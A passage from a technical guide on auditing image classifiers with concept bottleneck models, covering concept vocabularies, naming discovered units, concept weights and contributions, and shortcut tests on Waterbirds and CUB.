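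An auditor cannot attach a caption model to an existing classifier but can reuse the caption model's phrases. When Cagliyan and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's own concept list with these phrases, accuracy on CUB with five effective concepts was 76.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original list. They also used GPT-3.5 to check whether each phrase was associated with its class, and 92% passed, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's phrases. An auditor should not choose a vocabulary by this kind of pass rate, because a hospital tag has no association with bone age outside the dataset and would fail.

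General concept banks cover much more of the scene. Broden, the most widely used, combines four labelled datasets with about 1,200 concepts for objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. It can reveal reliance on a forest or a sofa, but its categories are not designed for watermarks or gel bubbles. Its example images can also match the task poorly. *CoProNN* (2024) found that Broden's examples of "striped" came from animals, while those of "dotted" and "chequered" came from clothing, materials or drawing software. A concept vector fitted to the clothing images may partly detect fabric.

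All these sources except captions need a person or language model to think of the concept first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies this as a general limit of probing for predefined concepts. Sparse autoencoders avoid it by discovering concepts in a network's features. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies one to the backbone of the model under study, using that model's training images. If the backbone encodes the hospital tag, the autoencoder may learn a unit for it even though nobody suspected it.

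Discovery can also miss concepts. To save effort, De Santis and colleagues discard rarely active units as long as this lowers the model's recovered performance by no more than about 1%. That figure is an average over all images, so a unit for a watermark on a few dozen photographs could be lost. The images used for discovery also matter, because a unit can seem to represent different things in different datasets, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns. People must also be able to recognise the concepts that discovery returns, so each concept usually needs a name.

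### How discovered concepts get names, and how the names go wrong

The simplest way to name a concept is to take the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary, as Discover-then-Name does. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two bridge units were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead, after cities with well-known bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the units got those more exact names. Naming errors like the first are dangerous when the dataset is biased. If the vocabulary has no good word for open water, the nearest one could be "gull", and a background would then look like a feature of the class.

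A longer vocabulary is not always better. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) scored descriptions of network units by how well they predicted the units' activations. A list of 8,438 class names, Broden labels and common nouns gave a correlation of 0.377, and the 20,000 most common English words gave 0.356. Replacing the vision-language model that matched words to images lowered the correlation more, to 0.324.

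Names can also be too broad. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) measures "parent confusion", where, for example, a unit for a car's side mirror is named "car". To address this, it considers where in the image the unit responds. In an audit, the same error could give the name "X-ray" to a unit that responds to a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.

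De Santis and colleagues ask a multimodal language model to name each unit. They show it ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, half of them chosen to resemble the activating images. This contrast is especially useful on a dataset like Waterbirds, where nearly every picture of water also contains a waterbird. If the comparison images include waterbirds on land, "waterbird" is no longer a plausible name for a unit that responds to water.

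De Santis and colleagues treat the names a language model gives to units as hypotheses. The language model labels up to about 1,000 images for each named concept, and they train a new concept layer on those labels. This should improve grounding, but it can hide a naming mistake. Suppose a unit responds to water and the language model names it "webbed feet". If the labels follow the name, the new layer will learn to detect feet and the bottleneck will lose its concept for water. De Santis and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the language model the unit's 25 most activating images alongside the name during labelling. An auditor should keep those images so that reviewers can judge a concept by what activates it.

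### What changes with the example images and the number of concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined three choices that developers of concept methods had mostly taken for granted. The first was the probe dataset, the concept-labelled images used to examine a model. They explained a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden.

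The explanations differed widely between ADE20k and Pascal. One method used a sparse linear model to predict the classifier's output from labelled concepts. For "hockey arena", the important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For corn fields, "dog" was important only with Pascal. NetDissect, which labels individual units, gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Concept vectors for the same 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 between the two datasets, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

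Some of this is probably due to vocabulary, since an explanation can't mention ice rinks if the dataset has no label for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images also contributes. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The vectors may be less alarming than they look, because two different directions can separate the same images, and these vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within their own datasets. Still, an auditor has no reason to expect them to agree on other images.

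Earlier work recommends a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and later work supports this. *CoProNN* confirmed that results are sensitive to the probe dataset, and found that generating new images from Broden's labels alone did not solve the problem. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) showed on a synthetic dataset that concept vectors can depend on position, so that "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" give different vectors. Example photographs of rulers should therefore show the rulers in the same range of positions as in the training images.

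Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets, toilets ought to be easier to learn. They trained linear classifiers on ResNet18 features and scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones, corrected for how common the positives are. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. They also compared ten random scene classes with the five most important concepts in each class's explanation. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class, and for bathrooms all five (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder.

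This is good evidence against reading such explanations as a sequence of steps in the network. It doesn't prove that the network ignores toilets, because the network could combine a weak toilet signal with many others. The recommendation to keep only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes also needs an exception in an audit. Water behind a bird would easily meet this criterion, but a small watermark might not, and the auditor would then lose the concept they wanted to test.

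Later methods differ in how they seek concepts that the model can learn. The label-free CBM deletes concepts that its backbone cannot reproduce well. De Santis and colleagues instead take concepts from the backbone itself, expecting them to be easier to learn. They report that their model predicts concepts better than earlier CBMs and is more accurate at the same sparsity.

In the last part of the study, the researchers tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, these participants marked which concepts were present, saw the resulting scores for four scene classes, and guessed which class the model had chosen. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

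| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | n/a | 60.0% |

Participants also chose their preferred trade-off between simplicity and correctness. Among them, 28% chose explanations with 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

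That limit reflects participants' preferences more than their performance. They guessed about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the recognition task with 64. They also had little background in machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations. Auditors have a different task, since they can notice that "lake" is a strange reason to call something a waterbird without finding the lake in a photograph. The limit is best read as applying to what a reviewer sees at once, so a vocabulary can contain thousands of concepts if each class uses only a few. Even so, a label-free CBM for ImageNet has roughly 30 weights for each of 1,000 classes, or about 30,000 weights to review.

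Later studies have followed this preference for short lists. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites the limit to support measuring how short explanations are, and most of its explanations needed eight concepts or fewer. AnyBottle is also designed to keep only the concepts that are needed. Shortening the list does not always reduce faithfulness. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts in several discovery methods, four of the methods barely improved or became worse on at least one measure.

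The proportion of correct concepts in a list matters as well as the list's length. In an example from the user study in *Clarity* (2026), one method displayed 20 concepts for a satellite image, 10 of them correct, while another displayed 54, 11 of them correct. A reviewer using the second list has to read 34 more concepts to gain one more correct concept.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used only six concepts in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, citing the work of Ramaswamy and colleagues as their reason. In one of their two studies, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Overall accuracy was 83% for people who saw the concepts, little different from the 81% for people who saw only the model's answer. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts without being able to change them were right 68% of the time,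 against 55%. That is encouraging for audits, which also depend on people noticing when a model is wrong. Across both studies, which had 705 participants in total, the concepts helped only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively interacted with the model.

### Testing whether a concept list suits the images

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a test that an auditor can run before fitting a bottleneck. A vision-language model scores each image against every concept, and the scores are standardised. For image *i*, the test takes the 100 highest activations $c_{ik}$, turns them into shares and computes their entropy:

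$$p_{ik} = \frac{e^{c_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k p_{ik} \log p_{ik}$$

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, about 4.61, when all 100 are equally active. As controls for the relevant concepts, the researchers used terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and random strings of letters. The results below are averages over images, using SAIL and CLIP as the vision-language models.

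| Dataset | Scoring model | Relevant concepts | Roman-law terms | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

Tapli and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the measure works across vision-language models. SigLIP also gives the relevant concepts the lowest entropy on all three datasets, but only by about 0.03. With CLIP, the measure rates Roman law concepts as a better fit for bird photographs than real bird attributes.

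The test is also weak at finding individual bad concepts. When they mixed 75% bird attributes with 25% random words and removed concepts to lower the entropy, 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when concepts were removed at random. Both figures are below the random words' 25% share of the mixture. Most importantly, entropy cannot reveal a missing concept, so a list that describes birds perfectly but contains no concepts for water could score very well.

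Tapli and colleagues gave an ordinary linear bottleneck for ImageNet100 random strings as concepts, and it still reached over 85% accuracy. This is consistent with the proof about random concepts by Srivastava and colleagues. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept layer, accuracy fell by roughly 25 points with irrelevant concepts. An auditor can run the same comparison on any bottleneck before treating its accuracy as evidence for its concept names.

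### A procedure for assembling the vocabulary

The following procedure combines these sources and adds controls, with Waterbirds and skin lesions as examples.

1. Start with how the images came about. List the places, devices, institutions and people involved, and write down what each could leave in a picture: water, forest, rulers, ink, borders, watermarks, blur. These are the suspected nuisance concepts, and they should be on the list for every class.

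2. Add the features that define the classes, from experts if possible and otherwise from a language model. Use the prompt about things commonly seen around each class as well as the one about its appearance.

3. Search the images for what nobody suspected, using captions or a sparse autoencoder. Include images that the classifier gets wrong. If a discovered concept has no convincing name, keep it under a number with its most activating images.

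4. Merge synonyms, but don't let automatic filters delete suspected nuisances for being rare, hard to learn or unrelated to the class name.

5. Check that each nuisance concept responds to what it names. For a ruler, paste one into some images and see whether the activation rises. If it doesn't, find better example images, or record the concept as untested. A zero weight on a concept that the bottleneck cannot detect would not clear the classifier.

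6. Add controls. Roman-law terms or random strings show how much weight a meaningless name can attract. A visible control is a closer match for a watermark: paste a small coloured square onto a random half of each class's images before fitting the bottleneck, so that the square cannot predict the class. Use several controls that are about as common as the suspected nuisances. With 19 controls, a nuisance concept that behaved just like them would outrank them all by luck about one time in 20, so an auditor with 20 suspects should expect roughly one false alarm.

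7. Give reviewers about 16 concepts per class at a time, and no more than 32, with example images. Mix in the controls without marking them. If reviewers find a convincing reason why a control should matter, their explanations for the other concepts deserve less trust. Publish the full vocabulary with the results, including the concepts that failed step 5, so that readers can see which biases the audit had no chance of finding.

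## Reading what a classifier depends on from concept activations and weights

An auditor who has the concept vocabulary and a linear label predictor can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to each class score. The score $s_j(x)$ of class *j* on image *x* is a bias plus the sum of each concept's weight times its activation, so concept *k* contributes $w_{jk}\,c_k(x)$.

A raw contribution can be hard to interpret, because it compares the image with an imaginary one on which every activation is zero. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compares it with an average image instead. If $\bar c_k$ is the average activation of concept *k* over the training images, the same score can be written as

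$$s_j(x) = \Big[b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,\bar c_k\Big] + \sum_k w_{jk}\,\big(c_k(x) - \bar c_k\big)$$

The bracket is the score of an average image, and each remaining term is what one concept adds or takes away because this image is unusual. Averaging those terms over the images of class *j* gives a measure for the whole class:

$$D_{jk} = w_{jk}\,\big(E[c_k \mid y=j] - E[c_k]\big)$$

Comparing each concept with its average lets a missing concept count as evidence. When Park's model recognised a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak, five of the eight largest contributions came from concepts that were less likely than average, such as a solid belly pattern. A classifier may also call a bird a landbird because there is no water in the background, and a list of the visible concepts would not reveal this.

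### Why activations and weights mislead on their own

An activation shows what the bottleneck detected, whether or not the label predictor uses it. The concept "lake" can have the highest activation on an image but a weight of zero.

A concept's weight shows how the predictor would respond to that concept, whether or not the image contains it. The weight also depends on the scale of the activations. If one concept's activations run from 0 to 0.1 and another's from 0 to 10, the first needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this problem by standardising activations before fitting the predictor, as does *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026). A standardised activation of 0 is the training-set average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, so weights on different concepts become comparable.

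Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ranked the concepts of a post-hoc CBM for CUB by weight, by activation and by their product. According to the image labels, the top concept was present in 39.2% of test images when they ranked by weight, 84.3% by activation and 49.3% by the product. Ranking by activation ignores the label predictor, so it can't show what decided the prediction. The product does show which concept contributed most, but that concept was absent from about half the images, a warning that the concepts may be poorly grounded. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

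A weight also doesn't reliably describe the class. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) interprets a positive weight as meaning that the concept co-occurs with the class in the dataset. This is a reasonable rough guide, but it failed badly in the post-hoc CBM that Aysel and colleagues examined. They compared the weights for "black eye colour" across the 200 species with the annotators' labels, using a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1, and got −0.63, so the weights tended to contradict the labels.

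### A worked example

The following classifier is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. It calls a bird a waterbird when the score is positive and a landbird otherwise:

$$\text{score} = 2.0\,\text{water} + 1.2\,\text{webbed feet} + 0.5\,\text{hooked beak} - 1.6$$

One photograph has activations of 0.9 for water, 0.7 for webbed feet and 0.6 for hooked beak.

| Concept | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Dataset mean | Contribution relative to the mean |
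|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Webbed feet | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Hooked beak | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions total 2.94, and subtracting 1.6 gives a score of 1.34, so the classifier predicts "waterbird". If the same bird stands on land and the water activation is 0.1, the score falls to −0.26 and the prediction becomes "landbird", although the bird has not changed. The raw contribution of water in the second photograph is +0.20, which looks like weak evidence for a waterbird. Relative to the mean, the contribution is −0.80, which correctly identifies water as the reason for the change.

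An auditor who has only the first photograph can try to get the same information by deleting the concept, which means replacing its activation with a baseline value and recomputing the score. Setting water to 0 gives a score of −0.46 and flips the answer, but setting it to its mean of 0.5 gives 0.54 and does not. Any baseline below 0.23 flips the answer, so whether the prediction "depends on water" by this test depends partly on which baseline the auditor chooses.

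Zero is a sensible baseline when activations cannot be negative and zero means the concept is absent. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) uses it for concepts of this kind. Zero makes less sense for CLIP similarity scores, because an image without water doesn't normally score zero for "water". *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) works with CLIP scores and replaces a deleted concept's score with its average across the classes. If the activations are standardised, zero is the training mean, so there is no choice to make between them, but deleting a concept still only makes the image average for that concept.

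The mean also has a weakness, since it depends on the mix of photographs. Suppose water has activation 0.9 in every photograph taken on water and 0.1 in every other. If half the photographs are on water, the mean is 0.5 and deletion leaves the answer unchanged. If one in ten is, the mean is 0.18, the score is −0.10 and the answer flips. For a question about backgrounds, the most useful baseline is probably the typical activation on the other background, here 0.1, because it corresponds to a photograph someone could take.

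Kazmierczak and colleagues also offer a measure that needs no baseline. For each concept, they find the smallest change in its score that alters the predicted class, then divide that change by the standard deviation of the concept's scores within the class. In the invented example, the water score would have to fall by 0.67.

### Different weights, identical predictions

If the invented classifier also had a "beach" concept whose activation always equaled that of "water", the two concepts' weights would affect the score only through their sum, so the data could not determine each weight separately.

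| Weights on water and beach | Score | Contribution of beach | Score with water set to 0 | Score with both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1.34 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.46 |
| 3 and −1 | 1.34 | −0.90 | −1.36 | −0.46 |

All three versions make identical predictions on every image, but an auditor would conclude from the first that beaches are irrelevant, from the second that they matter as much as water, and from the third that they are evidence against a waterbird. Deleting water alone doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it changes the predicted class in two versions but not in the other. Deleting both concepts gives the same result in all three, so only their joint effect is well defined. The auditor should report them as one group unless one of the methods for correlated concepts described in a later section can separate them.

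Sparse fitting does not remove the ambiguity. The usual penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2, 2 and 4 for the three versions. It rules out the third but does not distinguish between the other two. Oikarinen and colleagues add a small second penalty that is lower when weight is spread evenly, so their method would select the version with equal weights because of the penalty rather than any evidence in the photographs.

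Equally accurate models can rely on quite different concepts, even though real concepts seldom match exactly. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten CBMs per dataset from different random starting points. They kept those whose combined class and concept error was within 0.03 of the best, and pooled the ten most important concepts from each. Perfect agreement would have given a pool of ten concepts, but the pool had 51 on CUB and 43 on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. When they deliberately trained models to differ, the pools grew to 63 and 59. One of those models used "jungle" to recognise deer, while another of similar accuracy relied on it less.

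These models also differ in their concept extractors, so their disagreement doesn't come only from dividing weight differently among duplicate concepts. If the deployed classifier is itself a CBM, the alternative models only show what else the data would have allowed. If the bottleneck is a stand-in for another network, the auditor should fit it several times and report how often each suspected concept reaches the top of the list. A background concept that appears there in only one fit out of ten is weak evidence about the original network.

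### Ranking concepts for a class

With more than two classes, a single class's weights are ambiguous in another way. Adding 5 to the weight on "water" for every class raises all the scores equally and changes no prediction. Only the differences between classes matter, so it is safer to rank concepts by their contribution to the margin between two classes *a* and *b*:

$$m_k(x) = (w_{ak} - w_{bk})\,c_k(x)$$

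The measure from Visser and colleagues reduces to this for a linear predictor with a baseline of zero. They applied it to a ResNet50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Some concepts that mattered a great deal for "beagle" raised both breeds' scores, so they did little to separate the two. One beagle concept favoured the foxhound, though a ranking for the beagle class alone would have presented it as evidence for a beagle.

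The auditor can rank concepts for a whole class by averaging each concept's contribution over many images, as Rao and colleagues do. Rao and colleagues also count how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of an image's score, which is a sensible way to decide how many to show.

A shortcut can disappear from the ranking because of the auditor's choice of images. The auditor might run the invented classifier on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds on water. The water activation then averages 0.86 for waterbirds and 0.50 overall, so *D* is 2.0 × 0.36, or 0.72. On a balanced test set, where half of each class is on water, both averages are 0.50 and *D* is zero, even though the classifier and its dependence on water are unchanged.

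This is a risk on Waterbirds, whose test set has that balance. One remedy is to group images by predicted class instead of true class. Images that the model classifies as waterbirds will then show more water than average. Another is to report the average absolute contribution alongside the signed average. Visser and colleagues define both. In the balanced example, the absolute contribution of water, measured relative to the mean, averages 0.80, so the concept still ranks near the top.

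### Grouping errors by concept

An auditor can often learn more from errors than from class averages, because a shortcut mostly harms predictions on a minority of images. For each misclassified held-out image, the auditor subtracts each concept's contribution to the correct class from its contribution to the predicted class. The concept with the largest difference contributed most to the error.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) analyses an image of an electric ray that a CBM classified as a stingray. The scores were 1.97 for stingray and 1.65 for electric ray, a gap of 0.32. Zeroing any one concept that favoured the stingray by more than 0.32 would have put the correct class ahead. The concepts with the largest contributions to the two classes included "blue/green dots" and "sand ground". An auditor would worry more about the sand, but one image is weak evidence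 that the model relies on it in general.

To find patterns across individual errors, the auditor counts how often each concept ranks first among the errors, then makes the same count among correct predictions to the same class. Without that comparison, a concept that is merely common will seem to cause the errors. Suppose "water" ranks first in 60% of the landbirds that the model calls waterbirds. That is much more serious if "water" ranks first in 20% of correctly recognised waterbirds than if it also ranks first in 60% of them.

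A simpler version groups the images by true class and by whether the suspected concept's activation is high or low, then computes accuracy in each group. This approximates worst-group accuracy without background labels. It will miss part of the problem if the activation detects the background poorly, so the auditor should look through some images from each group.

### Comparing two datasets with the same classes

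A second dataset with the same classes can show whether a concept's importance comes from the classes or from one particular set of photographs. Kazmierczak and colleagues built a biased dataset in which all the cats were black and all the cars white, and an unbiased one with both colours of each. "Black" and "White" were far more important in the biased dataset, and "Black" fell to 15th place in the unbiased one. The classifier trained on the biased data also mistook a white cat for a car, and lowering the "White" score slightly changed its prediction to "cat".

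They measure a concept's importance by the distance between the two classes' distributions of scores for that concept. This works for their classifier because it is built directly from those distributions. But a linear label predictor can give zero weight to a concept that separates the classes perfectly, so the comparison has to include the weights.

If the auditor runs one fixed classifier on both datasets, the weights are the same and any change in *D* comes from the images. If they fit a separate label predictor to each dataset, both can change. Write $d$ for the difference $E[c_k \mid y] - E[c_k]$, and let A and B stand for the datasets. The change then splits exactly into two parts:

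$$w_A d_A - w_B d_B = \frac{w_A + w_B}{2}\,(d_A - d_B) + \frac{d_A + d_B}{2}\,(w_A - w_B)$$

The first part comes from the photographs and the second from what the predictor learned. In the invented example, suppose a predictor fitted to the balanced dataset gives water a weight of 0.4 instead of 2.0. Water's contribution falls from 0.72 to 0, with about 0.43 of the drop due to the photographs and 0.29 to the smaller weight. Only the second part is evidence that the new classifier depends less on water. The auditor has to use the same concept extractor on both datasets for this comparison, because otherwise "water" may not mean the same thing in each.

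### A Waterbirds classifier read and tested

Rao and colleagues published a real case in 2024 with their Discover-then-Name bottleneck. They trained it on the version of Waterbirds in which every training background matches the bird. The backbone was a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They fitted a sparse label predictor and then kept only the five largest weights for each class, which made the whole classifier short enough to read:

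| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

Five of the ten concepts do not name birds. "Forest", "beach" and "canoeing" clearly describe the scene. "Clic" has no obvious meaning, and "landing" could describe a bird or mean a place for boats, so sorting the list by hand took some judgement.

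To test whether the listed concepts mattered, Rao and colleagues removed the five non-bird concepts and measured accuracy again. They then restored those concepts and removed the five bird concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Concepts kept | Overall | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8 | 98.6 | 71.3 | 93.3 | 57.5 |
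| Bird concepts only | 89.4 | 96.8 | 86.6 | 91.4 | 71.3 |
| Non-bird concepts only | 60.8 | 95.0 | 28.5 | 85.8 | 28.8 |

The result supports this interpretation of the list. Removing the non-bird concepts raised accuracy by 15.3 points for landbirds on water and 13.8 points for waterbirds on land, and lowered it by less than two points on each of the familiar combinations. Both tests removed five concepts, so the number removed does not explain why one helped and the other did so much harm.

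The concept names did not capture all of the classifier's dependence on the background, however. With only bird concepts left, the classifier was still less accurate for waterbirds on land than on water, although the gap shrank from 35.8 points to 20.1. For landbirds, it shrank from 27.3 points to 10.2. The most likely explanation is that "gull" and "ducks" respond partly to the sea or the pond. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations CLIP has learned can carry over into the concepts, and give the example of "plane" being active on a picture of an airport terminal.

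At least one of the five non-bird concepts must also have carried some information about the bird, and "landing" is an obvious candidate. A classifier that used only the background would treat landbirds and waterbirds on land alike. Since this one labelled 95.0% of landbirds on land "landbird", it would then have recognised only about 5% of the waterbirds there, but it recognised 28.8%.

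## Checking a bottleneck trained on human concept labels

Rao and colleagues had no human labels for checking whether their "gull" concept responded only to the gull or partly to the sea behind it. An auditor can check much more when annotators have recorded which concepts each image shows and, in some datasets, where they appear.

Two faults can lead someone to misinterpret a bottleneck trained on human concept labels. The first is a bypass, in which the label predictor gets information by a route that avoids the named activations, so the activations and weights explain only part of the prediction. The second is poor grounding, in which an activation follows something other than what its name describes.

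To test for a bypass, the auditor records the activations on many images and trains a probe to predict the class from those numbers alone. If the probe is much less accurate than the model, the model has information that the activations don't show. To test grounding, the auditor changes the image. Blurring a bird's feet should lower the activation for "webbed feet", but blurring the water should not.

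In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of bird classifiers on CUB that used both kinds of test.

### How much the CUB labels can support

Most CBMs for CUB learn from class-level labels, which are the same for every image of a species. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the original per-image annotations for the same 112 concepts and found agreement on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that people were most certain about raised agreement to just 84% and discarded almost half the pairs.

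Some of the disagreement between the per-image annotations and the class-level labels occurs because body parts are out of sight. Males and females may also look different, in which case the majority vote leaves out the rarer plumage, and some per-image annotations are simply wrong. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had marked a concept as present but the class-level label was "absent".

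High concept accuracy therefore looks suspicious. An ordinary CBM trained on class-level labels matched about 95% of them on test images, but only 81% of the per-image annotations. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model predicting only visible concepts would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, so a model that scores 95% must be identifying the species and then predicting its typical concepts. Some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels comes from annotators' mistakes, which a good model need not repeat, so a model could score above 82% by predicting only visible concepts. But it could reach 95% this way only if mistakes explained most of the disagreement.

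Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the concepts identify a species without the image. They trained a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the true per-image annotations, and the best accuracy was 37.5%. CBMs on CUB usually exceed 70%. An image model can legitimately do better than 37.5% because it can detect how hooked a beak is, while the annotation records only whether it is hooked. The researchers therefore treat 37.5% as a reference point, and accuracy far above it as something to explain.

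### Probing for a bypass

For some models, part of the explanation is that the label predictor bypasses the concept activations the reader sees. A concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM, represents each concept by a single activation and by a list of numbers called an embedding, and its label predictor uses the embeddings. In this audit each embedding had 16 numbers, so the label predictor received 1,792 numbers while the reader saw 112 activations.

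Saralajew and colleagues define three gaps. Let $A_{\text{model}}$ be the model's own accuracy, and let $A_{\text{act}}$, $A_{\text{yes/no}}$ and $A_{\text{emb}}$ be the accuracies of probes on the activations, on the activations rounded to yes or no, and on the embeddings:

$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{act}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{encoding}} = A_{\text{act}} - A_{\text{yes/no}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{embedding}} = A_{\text{emb}} - A_{\text{act}}$$

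The encoding gap measures how much class information is in the exact size of the activations. The embedding gap measures how much class information is in the embeddings but not in the activations. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model and training labels | Model | Activations | Yes/no | Embeddings | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | n/a | 3.6 |
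| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | n/a | 1.0 |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 |

With per-image labels, a probe on the CEM's activations reaches 52.2% accuracy, while the model itself reaches 67.5%. The same kind of probe recovered the full accuracy from the embeddings, so the gap comes from information that is in the embeddings but missing from the activations, not from a weak probe. Concept accuracy did not reveal this gap, because it was nearly the same for the CEM (79.8%) and the CBM (80.2%).

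The ordinary CBM has no embeddings to provide a second route, so its 3.6-point gap is harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues note that they trained its label predictor together with the rest of the network but trained the probe only afterwards, which could account for some of the gap. An auditor shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a gap that small.

Rounding concept activations to yes or no hardly matters under class-level labels, probably because the yes-or-no answers already encode the species. When Saralajew and colleagues matched each image's rounded CEM activations to the nearest species pattern, they got the right species 70.5% of the time, and on average only about 4 of the 112 answers differed from the pattern. Rounding therefore doesn't remove class information from the activations.

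On a two-class task such as Waterbirds, the average bypass gap could be small even for a badly biased model, because almost any set of activations will separate waterbirds from landbirds when the birds appear on their usual backgrounds. The auditor should compute the gap separately for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

### Where the class information comes from

Closing the bypass doesn't explain why 69% of birds can be identified from the activations themselves when 37.5% can be identified from the true annotations. Saralajew and colleagues looked at four design choices that could let class information into the activations: how much of the image each feature covers, whether concepts share one set of features, whether the length of the feature vector affects the activation, and whether the class labels influence the concept extractor during training.

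The researchers varied how much of the image each feature depends on by replacing ResNet50, whose features cover most or all of the image, with BagNet, whose features each depend on one small patch. The images were 224 pixels wide, so a patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. In every version, they trained the concept extractor only on class-level concept labels and then fitted a probe to the activations, which made a bypass impossible.

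| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Species accuracy fell by 29 points at the first step, while concept accuracy fell by only 5. This suggests that much of the class information came from outside the patch where a concept is visible. The later steps are weaker evidence because a 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing, so the concepts become hard to recognise. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that changing the network may alter more than the size of the patch.

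Training the 33-pixel version on species and concepts together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The activations became more useful for identifying birds but less reliable as indicators of the concepts they are named after. This is a practical reason to use the sequential training described earlier.

The length of the feature vector matters because an ordinary activation is a product of three things:

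$$c_k(x) = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

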